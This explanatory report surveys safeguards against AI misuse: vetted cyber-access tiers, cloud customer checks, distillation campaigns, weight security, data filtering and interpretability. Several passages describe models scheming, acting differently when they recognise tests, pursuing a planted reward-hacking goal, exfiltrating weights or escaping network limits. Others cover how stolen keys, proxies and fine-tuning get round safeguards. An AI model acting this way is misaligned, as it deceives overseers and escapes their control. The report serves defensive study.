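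On 6 October Anthropic opened a broader, three-tier scheme to applicants and said Glasswing members would move to the highest tier. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes the scheme's newest model, Mythos 5.2, as the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, which anyone can buy, so a vetted customer gets the public model with fewer safeguards. Mythos 5.2 starts at $8 per million input tokens, compared with the $25 Anthropic set for Mythos Preview once the credits ran out, so vetting now restricts access far more than price does.

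| Tier | Who may apply | What it unlocks | Conditions and limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals aged 18 or over, businesses, governments | Fewer refusals on older general models, for defensive work | Review of identity and intended use; standard safeguards on the GPT-6.2 models |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Businesses | Fewer refusals on the newest general models; GPT-5.6-Cyber | Organisation-level approval; separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber |
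| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Malware analysis, incident response, checking whether flaws are real | Identity check and description of work; decision usually due in two days |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Evidence of professional work; up to 75 users; target of two weeks, currently longer |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | In-depth review together with the US government; up to 25 users; no target date |

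Even the highest tier has limits. Anthropic prohibits extortion, denial-of-service attacks and the mass destruction of data at every tier. Approval for cybersecurity leaves the biology safeguards in place, and life scientists apply through a separate programme. Anthropic also keeps data by default to monitor approved users, because a vetted user may still abuse their access. OpenAI writes in *Request Daybreak Access* that its checks "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse" and that they work in combination with its other safeguards.

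Anthropic can turn down a firm that has proved its identity, because it also considers other factors. An earlier October version of its *Cyber Verification Program* lists the risks that a government could compel an organisation to hand over its access and that capabilities could leak to others. Under that version, Anthropic would also be more cautious towards firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers.

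### Checks by cloud-computing providers

Amazon, Google and Microsoft resell access to hosted models through their cloud services, so a customer may have an account with one of them and none with the developer. Anthropic still vets applicants who come through these services. It asks them to open an Anthropic account, link their cloud account to it and run a command that proves they administer the cloud account.

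Admission also depends on the customer's cloud service. Anthropic's programme requires human review of automated safety flags by default, but Amazon Bedrock, which resells Claude, does not yet support it. For now, Anthropic admits Bedrock customers only if they already have an exemption from its data retention rules.

Cloud companies also rent out computers on which customers can run any software, including open-weight models. The model's developer has no contact with these users, so the cloud company may be the only one able to check them. Anderljung and Hazell's *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse* suggests know-your-customer schemes at cloud providers to keep people from developing or running harmful systems on rented machines. These checks are limited because the provider learns who rents a machine but usually not what they ask a model, and because people can run small enough models at home.

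US rules on these checks have moved slowly. An executive order of January 2021 told the Commerce Department to make US cloud providers verify the identity of their foreign customers. In January 2024 the department proposed a rule that would do this and also make providers report foreign customers who train large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. The department had not finalised the rule by January 2025, when President Trump revoked a later order that had called for the reporting requirement, but the 2021 order stayed in force.

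In June 2026 the Commerce Department went much further, using export controls to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) reported that the ban covered foreign nationals inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, and the government later lifted the controls.

Sorting customers by nationality would have been difficult even with a passport on file for every account. An identity check establishes who opened the account, but in a large organisation someone else may have written a given prompt. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned that a company might breach nationality-based controls if its foreign employees used the model indirectly, or if its internal tools and agents passed on their requests automatically.

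### Fake accounts, stolen logins and leaks

The largest documented failures involve copying models. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused the Chinese AI developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Their aim was distillation, training a weaker model on the outputs of a stronger one. Developers routinely do this with their own models, but Anthropic's terms did not allow these companies to do it with Claude. None of the three had responded publicly when TechInformed covered the accusations.

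The accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million of the total, according to AI Productivity's *Anthropic Caught DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, and MiniMax Distilling Claude at Scale*, and the requests focused on coding, reasoning and tool use. A filter for dangerous content would have been unlikely to stop them. Anthropic had to recognize that thousands of accounts were connected to see the problem.

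In an advisory of 8 September 2026, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency named the same three companies along with Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies said the six had obtained billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* reported that the companies allegedly spread millions of requests across accounts and platforms.

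These cases show that a well-funded organisation can get accounts by the thousand. They are weaker evidence about document checks, which Anthropic is still introducing for only a few uses. But document checks would not prevent all unauthorised access. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, a US House of Representatives committee found that Chinese users kept their access through proxies, resellers and overseas intermediaries after American developers tightened their controls. A reseller can pass every check under its real name and then serve customers the provider never sees. This is a good reason for OpenAI and Anthropic's rule that vetted customers may not share their access without separate permission.

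Stolen accounts also defeat the check, because the identity behind them is real. In a lawsuit made public in January 2025, Microsoft accused a group of using API keys (passwords that software uses to call a model) stolen from paying customers to reach OpenAI models on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft said the group had also sold access, with instructions for producing harmful images.

Both companies have since tightened logins for their cyber schemes. From 1 September 2026, OpenAI required individual Daybreak users to adopt hardware security keys, physical devices that confirm a login. From 15 December, Anthropic will require phishing-resistant logins even for its lowest tier and will no longer allow long-lived API keys in that tier. A stolen password will then be much less useful, though an attacker who takes over an employee's computer might still get in.

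Unauthorised parties have also gained access to a model under restricted release. At least a few got into Mythos within little more than a month of its announcement, according to an article on thevergetoday.pages.dev. Anthropic had approved only about 50 organisations at that point, but each had its own employees and systems to secure. The limits of 75 and 25 users in the present scheme at least reduce the number of logins that someone could steal or lend.

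### Privacy and the people left out

TechRadar reported that some Claude users worried Anthropic would store their identity documents and use them for other purposes. Anthropic says that it does not train models on this data or copy the images to its own systems, and that its contract with Persona restricts what Persona may do with them. These measures address reuse fairly well, but Persona still holds images of passports and faces that could be stolen, and Anthropic says it will hand over data when the law requires it.

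Asking only people who want risky capabilities to identify themselves protects privacy much better than checking everyone, which is an argument for tiers. But applicants share more than proof of identity. Anthropic's 30-day data retention also covers Mythos models by default, and a security team's conversations may describe unpatched vulnerabilities in its own systems. Anthropic plans to let eligible organisations keep the data on infrastructure they control, where automated monitoring would still run.

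Vetting also turns away people with legitimate work. An independent researcher who writes exploits for a living cannot apply for either company's offensive tier. Automated checks also make mistakes. In *ID Verified, Then Locked Out by OpenAI*, a post on the company's forum, a customer complained of being refused without explanation after passing the identity check. One complaint doesn't show how often this happens. Under its terms, OpenAI will not override a result by hand or explain an individual decision, although some applicants can retry or appeal. Anthropic lets rejected applicants try again after seven days.

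The June export order showed the harm that exclusion could do on a larger scale. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Prompted to Take Down Access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reported that more than 50 security leaders signed a letter saying the restrictions would make it harder for their industry to find and fix flaws while attackers still had other AI tools. They were objecting to a government ban, but the same reasoning applies to any vetting scheme that is slow or too strict.

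The companies have responded partly with funding. In September, OpenAI announced in *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* that it was committing $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support for people who defend essential services. Subsidies help a hospital that cannot afford the tools, but not a researcher who fails the check.

For some of those left out, it is better to provide the model's results without access to the model. Anthropic lets approved security firms use its models on a client's behalf, as long as the client receives only finished work that the firm's staff have reviewed. It is also putting Mythos into existing security products, according to its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*. A small company can then have its code checked without its staff having to pass a background check. This works for repairing software but not for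 independent research, because the researcher needs to direct the model.

### Who gets the strongest models first

Tiered access also concentrates capability in the organisations that qualify for it. Glasswing's launch partners, which included several of the world's largest technology companies, received a model that could find flaws in their competitors' products as well as their own. The US government now helps decide who gets Anthropic's highest tier, which may worry organisations in other countries. Anthropic can also withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

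Anthropic defended the first round by arguing that the partners' systems make up a very large part of what attackers can target worldwide, so repairing them also protects people who never use the model. This is persuasive for widely used software, but less so for the specialised equipment in a small country's power grid, which no launch partner maintains. The argument also depends on flaws being repaired, and we can't tell from the count of 10,000 flaws found how many have been fixed.

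Anderljung and Hazell offer a reasonable test for limits on access, which they consider most justified when the potential harm is severe, other measures are too weak on their own, and developers can target the limits narrowly. A model that finds serious flaws in every major operating system meets the first condition, and past jailbreaks suggest that filters alone are not enough. Whether the limits are narrow enough depends on how many legitimate applicants the companies reject, and neither company's terms give that number.

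The vetted group's advantage should also shrink with time. Anthropic wrote in April that comparable abilities would soon spread, possibly to people with no commitment to using them safely. If so, restricted access gives defenders little more than a head start, and its value depends on how much software they repair before others catch up. Anthropic suggested that an independent body, with members from industry and government, might eventually be better suited to run large projects of this kind. For now, the developers choose who gets the head start, with the US government involved at the top tier.

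## Protecting weights and removing dangerous knowledge

Vetted defenders keep their head start only while attackers have no comparable model. Attackers can get one if someone steals a hosted model's weights, or if a developer publishes the weights of a model that is nearly as good. Filters and identity checks don't help in either case, because they are part of the hosting service, and attackers with the weights can run the model without that service.

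### What the holder of the weights can change

Anyone who has a model's weights and enough hardware can try as often as they like to get a harmful answer. In the earlier example, account bans cut a persistent attacker's chance of success from 63% to 2%, but nobody can ban a person who runs the model on their own machine.

Refusal training is preserved when a model's weights are copied, but undoing it takes little equipment. The explainer *What "Open-Weight AI" Means* describes LoRA, a method that can adapt a model to a specialised task in hours on one high-end graphics processor. Businesses use it to teach a model their own field, and the same procedure with different examples can remove refusals.

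Some open-weight models refuse few harmful requests even before anyone modifies them to remove refusals. The Chinese developer Z.ai's GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI gave it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Moonshot's Kimi K3 helped British and US government testers develop exploits without refusing, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

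A developer also cannot recall a model that people have downloaded. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* points out that the developer loses much of its ability to restrict access, monitor use or update safeguards. This matters for loss of control as well as misuse. A company that discovers its hosted model deceives users can withdraw it, but copies of an open-weight model keep running until each owner stops them.

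### Guarding the file

The usual reference on weight theft is *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report for the US research institute RAND by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues. It identifies 38 ways to attack weights and defines five security levels, according to a summary by Irregular, a security firm whose chief executive co-wrote the report. Each level addresses a stronger attacker than the one before. A developer at level 1 can fend off amateurs, one at level 3 should withstand criminal syndicates and insiders, and level 5 is for a developer that a leading state has made a priority target.

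The first group of controls limits who can read the weights. The developer keeps few copies, stores them centrally, and requires a second person to approve access. These rules can be inconvenient for researchers, who need to run the model all day. *Security*, a talk published by FAR.AI, mentions that developers sometimes still keep weights on researchers' own computers and laptops.

Most employees need the model's answers but have no reason to copy its weights. A hardened interface takes their requests and returns only text. The developer keeps the software behind it small enough to inspect closely for flaws that would expose the weights.

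Limiting outgoing data makes model weights slow to steal because the files are so large. Kimi K3's weights take up about 1.56 terabytes, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. If machines storing a file that size could send out only 10 gigabytes a day, a thief would need about five months to copy it, and security staff would have that long to notice. The limit is harder to apply to machines that serve customers. A provider that generates 500 billion tokens a day, at about four bytes each, sends out two terabytes of ordinary answers, which is more than the size of Kimi K3's weights, so it has to limit each connection separately and look for weights disguised as normal traffic.

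Developers publish only some of their security measures. Anthropic reported in May 2025 that it required two people to authorise access to weights and had introduced preliminary limits on outgoing data. Its controls at the time were aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers, so they fell well short of level 5. The company is currently delaying training, partly to improve security.

Level 5, the highest level on the scale, is still being defined. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, published in 2026, turns RAND's idea into requirements for AI data centres. It describes the level only as security that "could plausibly thwart" top-priority operations by the world's most capable cyber institutions.

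Even if a model's weights were perfectly protected, there would be other ways to copy its abilities. The distillation campaigns against Claude needed only its answers. A rival could also steal the methods behind a model and train its own. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) counts 44 ways to attack such know-how. It is harder to guard than weights because it is spread across code, documents and people's heads, and an employee can pass some of it on in a short conversation.

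### When the model is the thief

Unlike filters and identity checks, weight security also protects against loss of control. A model that copied its weights to an outside computer could run where its developer cannot stop it. A limit on outgoing data slows this transfer just as it slows a human thief's, because it restricts the number of bytes sent, regardless of who sends them.

Other controls need some adjustment to work against a misaligned model. Requiring two people to approve access helps only if the model cannot impersonate one of them or persuade both. The model also starts with more access than most thieves, because it already runs on machines that hold its weights. Developers increasingly let agents write and run code on nearby systems, perhaps including the code that enforces the limits. Defences against dishonest employees are therefore more useful here than defences that only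 keep outsiders out, although the threat of prison, which may restrain an employee, presumably has no effect on a model.

An escaped model would also need somewhere to run. Tom's Hardware reports that one common software package for running Kimi K3 calls for at least eight of Nvidia's GB300 processors. A model of that size would have to rent such machines, break into them or get a person to provide them, so identity checks at cloud companies could become a second barrier.

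But a model can do harm without taking its weights anywhere. In the British incident of July 2026, the agents reached the live internet from the computers the institute was running them on. Preventing this requires network isolation, which limits what a running model can reach.

### Removing knowledge before release

Once a model's weights have been released or stolen, the only safeguards left are those built into the weights. The most thorough approach is to keep dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it.

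*Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested this approach for knowledge related to biological weapons. To compare filtered with unfiltered training data, the researchers trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (another word for weights). They limited the computation needed for filtering by using a keyword list to pick out suspicious documents, then running a classifier on only those to select which to remove. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

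To simulate an attack, the team then retrained the filtered models on text about biological threats. The models substantially resisted up to 10,000 training steps and 300 million tokens of this text. Their resistance lasted more than ten times as long as that of models whose safeguards were added after training, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. By comparison, a few dozen examples can be enough to undo refusal training.

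The main obstacle for this attacker would be finding the text. The largest attack took about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations by the usual rule of thumb (six operations per parameter per token), which a single high-end processor can finish in less than a day. A person without a scientific background would struggle to assemble 300 million tokens of relevant material, but a state laboratory probably would not. Filtering therefore seems most useful against less skilled attackers, who would benefit most from a model's help.

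The filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone put it in the prompt or a search tool retrieved it, and better filtering cannot prevent this. Many models now work as agents with web access, so a filtered model may be able to look up part of what it never learned.

Two other methods avoid training a new model from scratch. In unlearning, the developer trains a finished model to do badly on a dangerous subject, for example by scrambling its internal activity whenever the subject comes up, while a second training goal preserves its other abilities. Unlearning takes much less compute than training from scratch and can address a danger discovered late. However, the knowledge may be suppressed rather than removed from the weights, in which case further training can quickly restore it.

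Tamper-resistance training tries to prevent that recovery. The developer simulates an attacker's retraining and adjusts the weights until the simulated attack makes little progress. This gives some protection against the attacks the developer thought of, but a real attacker can choose different data or training settings. The results of *Deep Ignorance* suggest that filtering works better than safeguards of this kind, at least for factual knowledge and at the scale of the models it tested.

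### Moonshot's cuts to Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026 Moonshot applied the idea to a model several hundred times larger, Kimi K3.1 Pro. Its weights came out on 4 November, and it is the strongest open-weight model available. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot had noticed its models getting better at hacking as it scaled up the later stages of training, although it had not set out to teach them this. The company traced the improvement to security content in its general training data and to security tasks in its reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. It removed both and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

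Moonshot measured the effect of cutting the model's hacking skills by having it try to exploit recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choosing. A version trained without the cuts succeeded on 90.5% of the tasks, the released version on 81% and the older Kimi K3 on 33.3%, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

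The cuts therefore took away about a sixth of the improvement over K3. The released model fails twice as often as the uncut one, but this will hardly hinder an attacker with several flaws to choose from. Removing hacking skill is probably harder than removing knowledge of pathogens, because writing an exploit depends heavily on programming ability, which the developer wants to keep. The cuts also came too late to undo what K3 had already learned, because, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, the model is a further-trained version of K3.

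Still, the lower score affected what was freely available. Moonshot's figures put a rival open model, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, at 85.7%. Only the uncut Kimi would have set a record for open models on this test. A useful next experiment would be to retrain the public weights on exploit examples and measure how quickly the model regains the 9.5 points.

Moonshot says it aims not to release open weights that "would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". It says K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. But an open model can meet this standard and still give attackers capabilities that they previously had to get past the closed models' filters and account checks to use.

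### How long hosted safeguards hold a capability back

A closed model's safeguards can do less good once an equally capable open model is available. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the lag between closed and open models by finding the first publicly available closed model to reach a given open model's overall score. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro had the score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

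Estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind the frontier tend to be longer for hacking. *Open-weight models*, a page where the research group Epoch AI tracks this lag, put it at six to seven months for hacking in October. Earlier in the year, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

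| Estimate | Ability compared | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | Overall score, best open model (Kimi K3.1 Pro) | 93 days |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Overall score, best US open model (Amazon Ergo) | 177 days |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber | 6–7 months |
| UK AISI, summer 2026 | Cyber | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, from January 2026 | Overall score, average | 4 months |

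The estimates differ partly because they compare different models. Epoch AI's October figure is based on GLM 5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*, and K3.1 Pro's weights came out afterwards. The choice of test also matters. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier analysis of 17 benchmarks, found open models four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten months behind on private ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test, even by accident, so the figure from private tests is probably the better guide to how useful a model would be in a new attack.

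A lag measured on the day of an open release also understates how long the safeguards had mattered, because open releases come in jumps and closed models keep their lead between them. K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when its weights came out, but it was the first open-weight model to pass Fable 5, which Anthropic had launched in June. By Raschka's dates, Fable 5's overall level had been available only behind a provider's safeguards for up to 148 days.

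For a company such as Anthropic, this means that a filter on a particular ability prevents most of the misuse it ever will in the first several months. After that, strengthening the filter mainly inconveniences honest customers. If the lag stays constant, though, hosted safeguards will always matter for some recent set of abilities, which includes the most dangerous ones that anyone sells.

The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports UK AISI's warning that a shorter lag between frontier and open models leaves defenders less time to prepare. A few months can be enough to fix a known flaw in a web browser, but not to replace the control systems in a power grid. Epoch AI found that the open model GLM 5.3 could take Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users and turn them into working attacks, for about $1,000 per release. In such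 cases defenders may have only days to respond.

*Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) overstated the case in June when it concluded that open models had undercut the effort to restrict hosted ones. Weeks later, British and US government testers had Kimi K3 attack a simulated company network. It reached step 17 on average, while the leading US models averaged 28.5, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. The later steps were also harder. K3.1 Pro has since become much better at writing exploits, but so have the closed models it is measured against.

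Tom's Hardware suggests that the lag could grow to nine months as the United States restricts Chinese developers' access to chips and American companies get better at blocking distillation. Attackers with little money face a further delay because of the hardware they need. In a September comparison, the best open model that fitted on a single graphics processor scored 23 points below the overall leader, while the best that fitted on one server scored 10 points below. Attackers without a data centre can rent one, but they would then have to pass whatever checks the cloud company makes. Anyone who stole a frontier model's weights would face no lag.

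### Why publish weights at all

Many organisations prefer open weights for reasons unrelated to safety. They can keep confidential data on their own computers, adapt a model to their work, and keep using it when the provider raises prices or retires it. After the White House suggested in July 2026 that it might ban Chinese models, 235 companies, including Microsoft, Nvidia, Google and OpenAI, signed a letter against restricting open models, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*.

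Open models also serve defenders whom hosted safeguards turn away. An independent researcher who cannot apply for either company's offensive tier can download a model instead, and Hugging Face used one to respond to an attack after closed models had refused to help. In *Open-Weight Models Are Catching Up*, Pedhapati, Jaiswal and Maini complain more about hidden refusals, where a hosted model quietly does worse on security work and the user cannot tell why, than about explicit ones. Their company, Hacktron, which sells AI security testing, had eight models search the same web application for 15 flaws that the application's maintainers had since fixed. The open models trailed the best closed ones, but the gap was small enough that the paper presents them as a way to reduce dependence on a single provider.

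This argument is more persuasive because defenders do not always need the strongest model. Moonshot gives the example of older software that nobody has reviewed for years, where even a model some months behind the frontier may find many flaws. But attackers can use the same model to search the same software. Which side gains more depends on whether the owners fix the flaws they find, and owners of neglected software are often the slowest to do so.

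The benefit to safety research is easier to defend. Outside researchers need the weights to study a model's internal activity or to test whether its safeguards survive retraining. A company could give selected researchers access to a closed model, but it would be choosing its own examiners. A smaller or older model is enough for some of this work. *Deep Ignorance*, for example, reported useful findings from models far too weak to cause concern.

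Developers who publish a model's weights usually keep its training data secret, which limits what outsiders can check. Anyone can now measure how well Kimi K3.1 Pro writes exploits, but they would need the training data to find out what Moonshot's filter missed.

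## Reading a model's internal activity and written reasoning

Filters, identity checks and weight security mostly guard against people, but a developer also has to decide whether to trust the model itself. The natural first step is to watch how it behaves, but OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* explains that nobody can put a model in every situation it might encounter. Developers test it in a limited number of settings and then have to judge how far the results carry over.

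Test results are a less reliable guide to a model's behaviour in real use if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Researchers therefore also examine the model's internal activity and the reasoning it writes before it acts.

### When a model recognises a test

OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research tried to train models out of scheming, which means pretending to be aligned while secretly pursuing another agenda. They taught OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini to read and reason about a set of rules against scheming before acting. They then measured how often the models took covert actions, which means deliberately withholding or distorting information that matters to the task. After the training, the rate fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini, according to OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025).

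The training also made the models more likely to write that they suspected a test. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* reports that covert actions became more common when researchers removed such remarks from the models' written reasoning, and rarer when they added them. Some of the thirtyfold improvement may therefore disappear when a model treats its work as real.

A model that recognises a test can also behave worse than it would in real use. OpenAI studied models that often reason about what an evaluator wants, and found that they respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. For example, a model that thinks an exercise is testing its hacking skill might treat a warning as another obstacle to get around. Models with better test scores tended to behave better in real use, so the tests are still useful for comparing models even if they don't accurately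 measure how often models misbehave.

Newer models more often recognise when they are being tested. Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes the model's system card (the safety report a developer publishes with a model), which says GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this than GPT-6 Astra did. Zvi's *Gemini 4 Argon* also reports a large increase for Google's model.

Tests also miss failures simply because they are short. A model that works on a problem for a long time has more chances to do something unwanted. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) reported that the company had paused internal access to such a model because employees' use had revealed new kinds of failure that the pre-release tests did not catch.

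### Activation probes

A language model represents each token of text as a long list of numbers, called activations, and recalculates the list at each of its layers. An activation probe turns one of these lists into a probability, for instance the probability that the model is being deceptive:

probability = σ(w·h + b)

- h is the list of activations at the layer the researchers have chosen.
- w is a list of the same length, which holds the probe's own weights. To get w·h, the probe multiplies each activation by the matching weight and adds up the results.
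- b is a single number that shifts the total up or down.
- σ is the sigmoid function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which converts any total into a number between 0 and 1.

Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes an imaginary model with three neurons, whose activations average (0.8, 0, 0.35) on text about cats. If a probe for cats has learned w = (4, −1, 2) and b = −3, the average cat text gives a total of 3.2 + 0.7 − 3 = 0.9, which σ converts to a probability of 71%. A text with activations of (0.1, 0.6, 0.2) gives a total of −2.8, or a probability of about 6%. Real probes do the same calculation with thousands of numbers.

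To train a probe, researchers record the model's activations on examples they have labelled, then adjust w and b until the probe separates the two groups. The model does not change. Probes take little compute to run, and Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found that probes for detecting jailbreaks did about as well as a separate classifier 2% the size of the model being guarded.

Examples of deception are harder to label than texts about cats, because researchers often cannot tell whether a model is being deceptive, which is why they want the probe. They can instruct a model to lie and record its internal activity, but a probe trained this way may learn to detect the request for a lie instead of the lying itself. It could then miss lies that a model tells on its own initiative. If all the examples concern financial fraud, the probe may just respond to talk of money.

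Researchers can get better evidence by changing the activations and seeing whether the model's behaviour changes. Anthropic did this before it released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. The model had behaved very well in tests but often remarked that it was being tested, so researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with recognising tests. Sonnet then misbehaved somewhat more often. Anthropic had to know before release how much the model's good behaviour depended on recognising tests, and a simple method was enough to find out. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind presents this work as an influential case study in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*.

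### Breaking activity into features

A probe can detect only what researchers trained it to detect. To find something nobody has thought to look for, researchers need a list of the concepts a model is using.

Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread* describes how networks often seem to pack many unrelated concepts into one neuron, which makes it hard to interpret a model by checking what each neuron responds to. A concept may correspond to a combination of neurons. In Astral Codex Ten's example, neurons 1 and 2 firing together might mean "cat", 1 and 3 "chair", and 2 and 3 "bread". Because 1,000 neurons form 499,500 different pairs, combinations let a model represent many more concepts than it could with one neuron per concept.

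In 2023 researchers began to extract such combinations, called features, with a sparse autoencoder. This is a small network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a few ingredients at a time:

h ≈ c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each d is a feature's direction, a fixed pattern of activations. Each f measures how strongly that feature is present in the text, and c is a constant. Training penalises the autoencoder for rebuilding h inaccurately and for using many features at once, so most f values are zero for any given token. Researchers then name each feature by looking at the passages where it is strongest.

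Many of the names researchers gave to features turned out to fit badly. Astral Codex Ten recounts that a feature labelled "God" might respond to any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, and sometimes to text with no logical connection to religion. By 2024 and 2025, different teams were also getting different features from the same model. When researchers tried to use features for practical jobs such as lie detection, they generally did no better than with simpler methods.

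If a feature called "deception" stays inactive, a developer cannot conclude that the model is honest, because the autoencoder may have split deception across several features or left part of it out. Features are more useful for suggesting what to investigate next than for checking that a model is safe.

### Translating activity into text

Two newer methods produce words directly. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a pair of models that begin as copies of the model under study. The first turns a list of activations into a short English description. The second is trained to reconstruct the activations from that description alone. Training rewards the pair for close reconstructions, so the description has to carry information about the activations.

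Although nothing in this training requires the descriptions to be true or even readable, the team found that they became more informative during training in all three Claude models it tried. For example, they revealed what the model had inferred about a user's occupation.

Anthropic used the method in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before release. In one test, Opus learned that an engineer who was having an affair planned to shut it down. It declined to blackmail the engineer and gave ethical reasons, without mentioning that the situation might be a test. The Decoder reported that the descriptions of the model's internal activity included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". In 10 of 16 evaluations, the method found that the model recognized the test without saying so in more than 5% of cases. In most of the 16, the model's written reasoning hardly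 ever mentioned being tested.

A description can be wrong in its details and still help the second model reconstruct the activations. For instance, it might name the wrong motive for a refusal if the real motive produces similar activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their findings by using other interpretability techniques and varying the prompts. An auditor should do the same before drawing conclusions about the model from a single alarming sentence.

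The Jacobian lens translates a middle layer's activations into words without using a second model. To do this, it estimates how small changes in those activations would affect the model's later computation, averaged over many pieces of text. If someone asks for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, such a tool might show "Texas" in the middle layers although the model writes only "Austin". Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report preliminary results for an improved version that discards the noisiest parts of the average and shows these intermediate steps more reliably.

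### Audits of models with a planted goal

Nobody knows for certain what goals an ordinary model has, so researchers test their methods on models they have deliberately given a goal. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model the goal of getting high scores from the reward model, the program that rates answers during training. A developer might plausibly create this goal by accident.

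The team first trained a model on invented documents that described 52 biases of reward models, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. It then trained the model to exploit most of these biases and not to disclose that it did so. The finished model also exploited biases that had appeared only in the documents, which suggests that it had learned a general goal of exploiting reward model biases as well as the specific behaviors it was trained to perform.

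Four other teams, who knew nothing about the goal or the training, then had three days to find out what was wrong with the model. The three teams that had its weights and training data all discovered the goal. Their methods included sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data, and prompts designed to make the model reveal the goal. The fourth team could only talk to the model and did not find the goal.

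The experiment shows the value of access to a model's insides, but it is weaker evidence about interpretability, because the successful teams could search training data that described the planted biases in plain English. A naturally misaligned model might have learned its goal from thousands of small rewards, with no document describing it.

Anthropic later gave the same puzzle to AI agents. In *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025), a single agent found the root cause in 13% of attempts, and combining the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. Agents can repeat an audit hundreds of times, so researchers can compare tools much more precisely than they could with four teams of people.

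In a test of this kind, agents equipped with natural language autoencoders outperformed agents with other tools at investigating a deliberately misaligned model, and they could succeed even without its training data. This is better evidence for interpretability than the 2025 audit, because the agents could not look up the answer in that data. In both tests, however, someone had given the model a specific goal, and the auditors had reason to suspect that something was there. A developer auditing a new model might have nothing to find, or might need to detect several weak tendencies that appear only in unusual circumstances.

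### Reading the chain of thought

Written reasoning is much easier to use than activations. A model that plans to cheat on a programming task may write down its plan first, and another model can then read it and raise an alert. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) uses "monitorability" to mean how reliably a monitor can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions.

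The prospects for monitoring written reasoning looked good for a time. An earlier OpenAI paper, *Monitoring Monitorability*, found most leading models fairly but not perfectly monitorable. Longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor, and more reinforcement learning did not reduce monitorability much. According to the paper, a developer could also improve monitoring by replacing a large model that reasons briefly with an equally capable smaller model that reasons at length. The smaller model would need more computing power overall but would give a monitor more reasoning to read.

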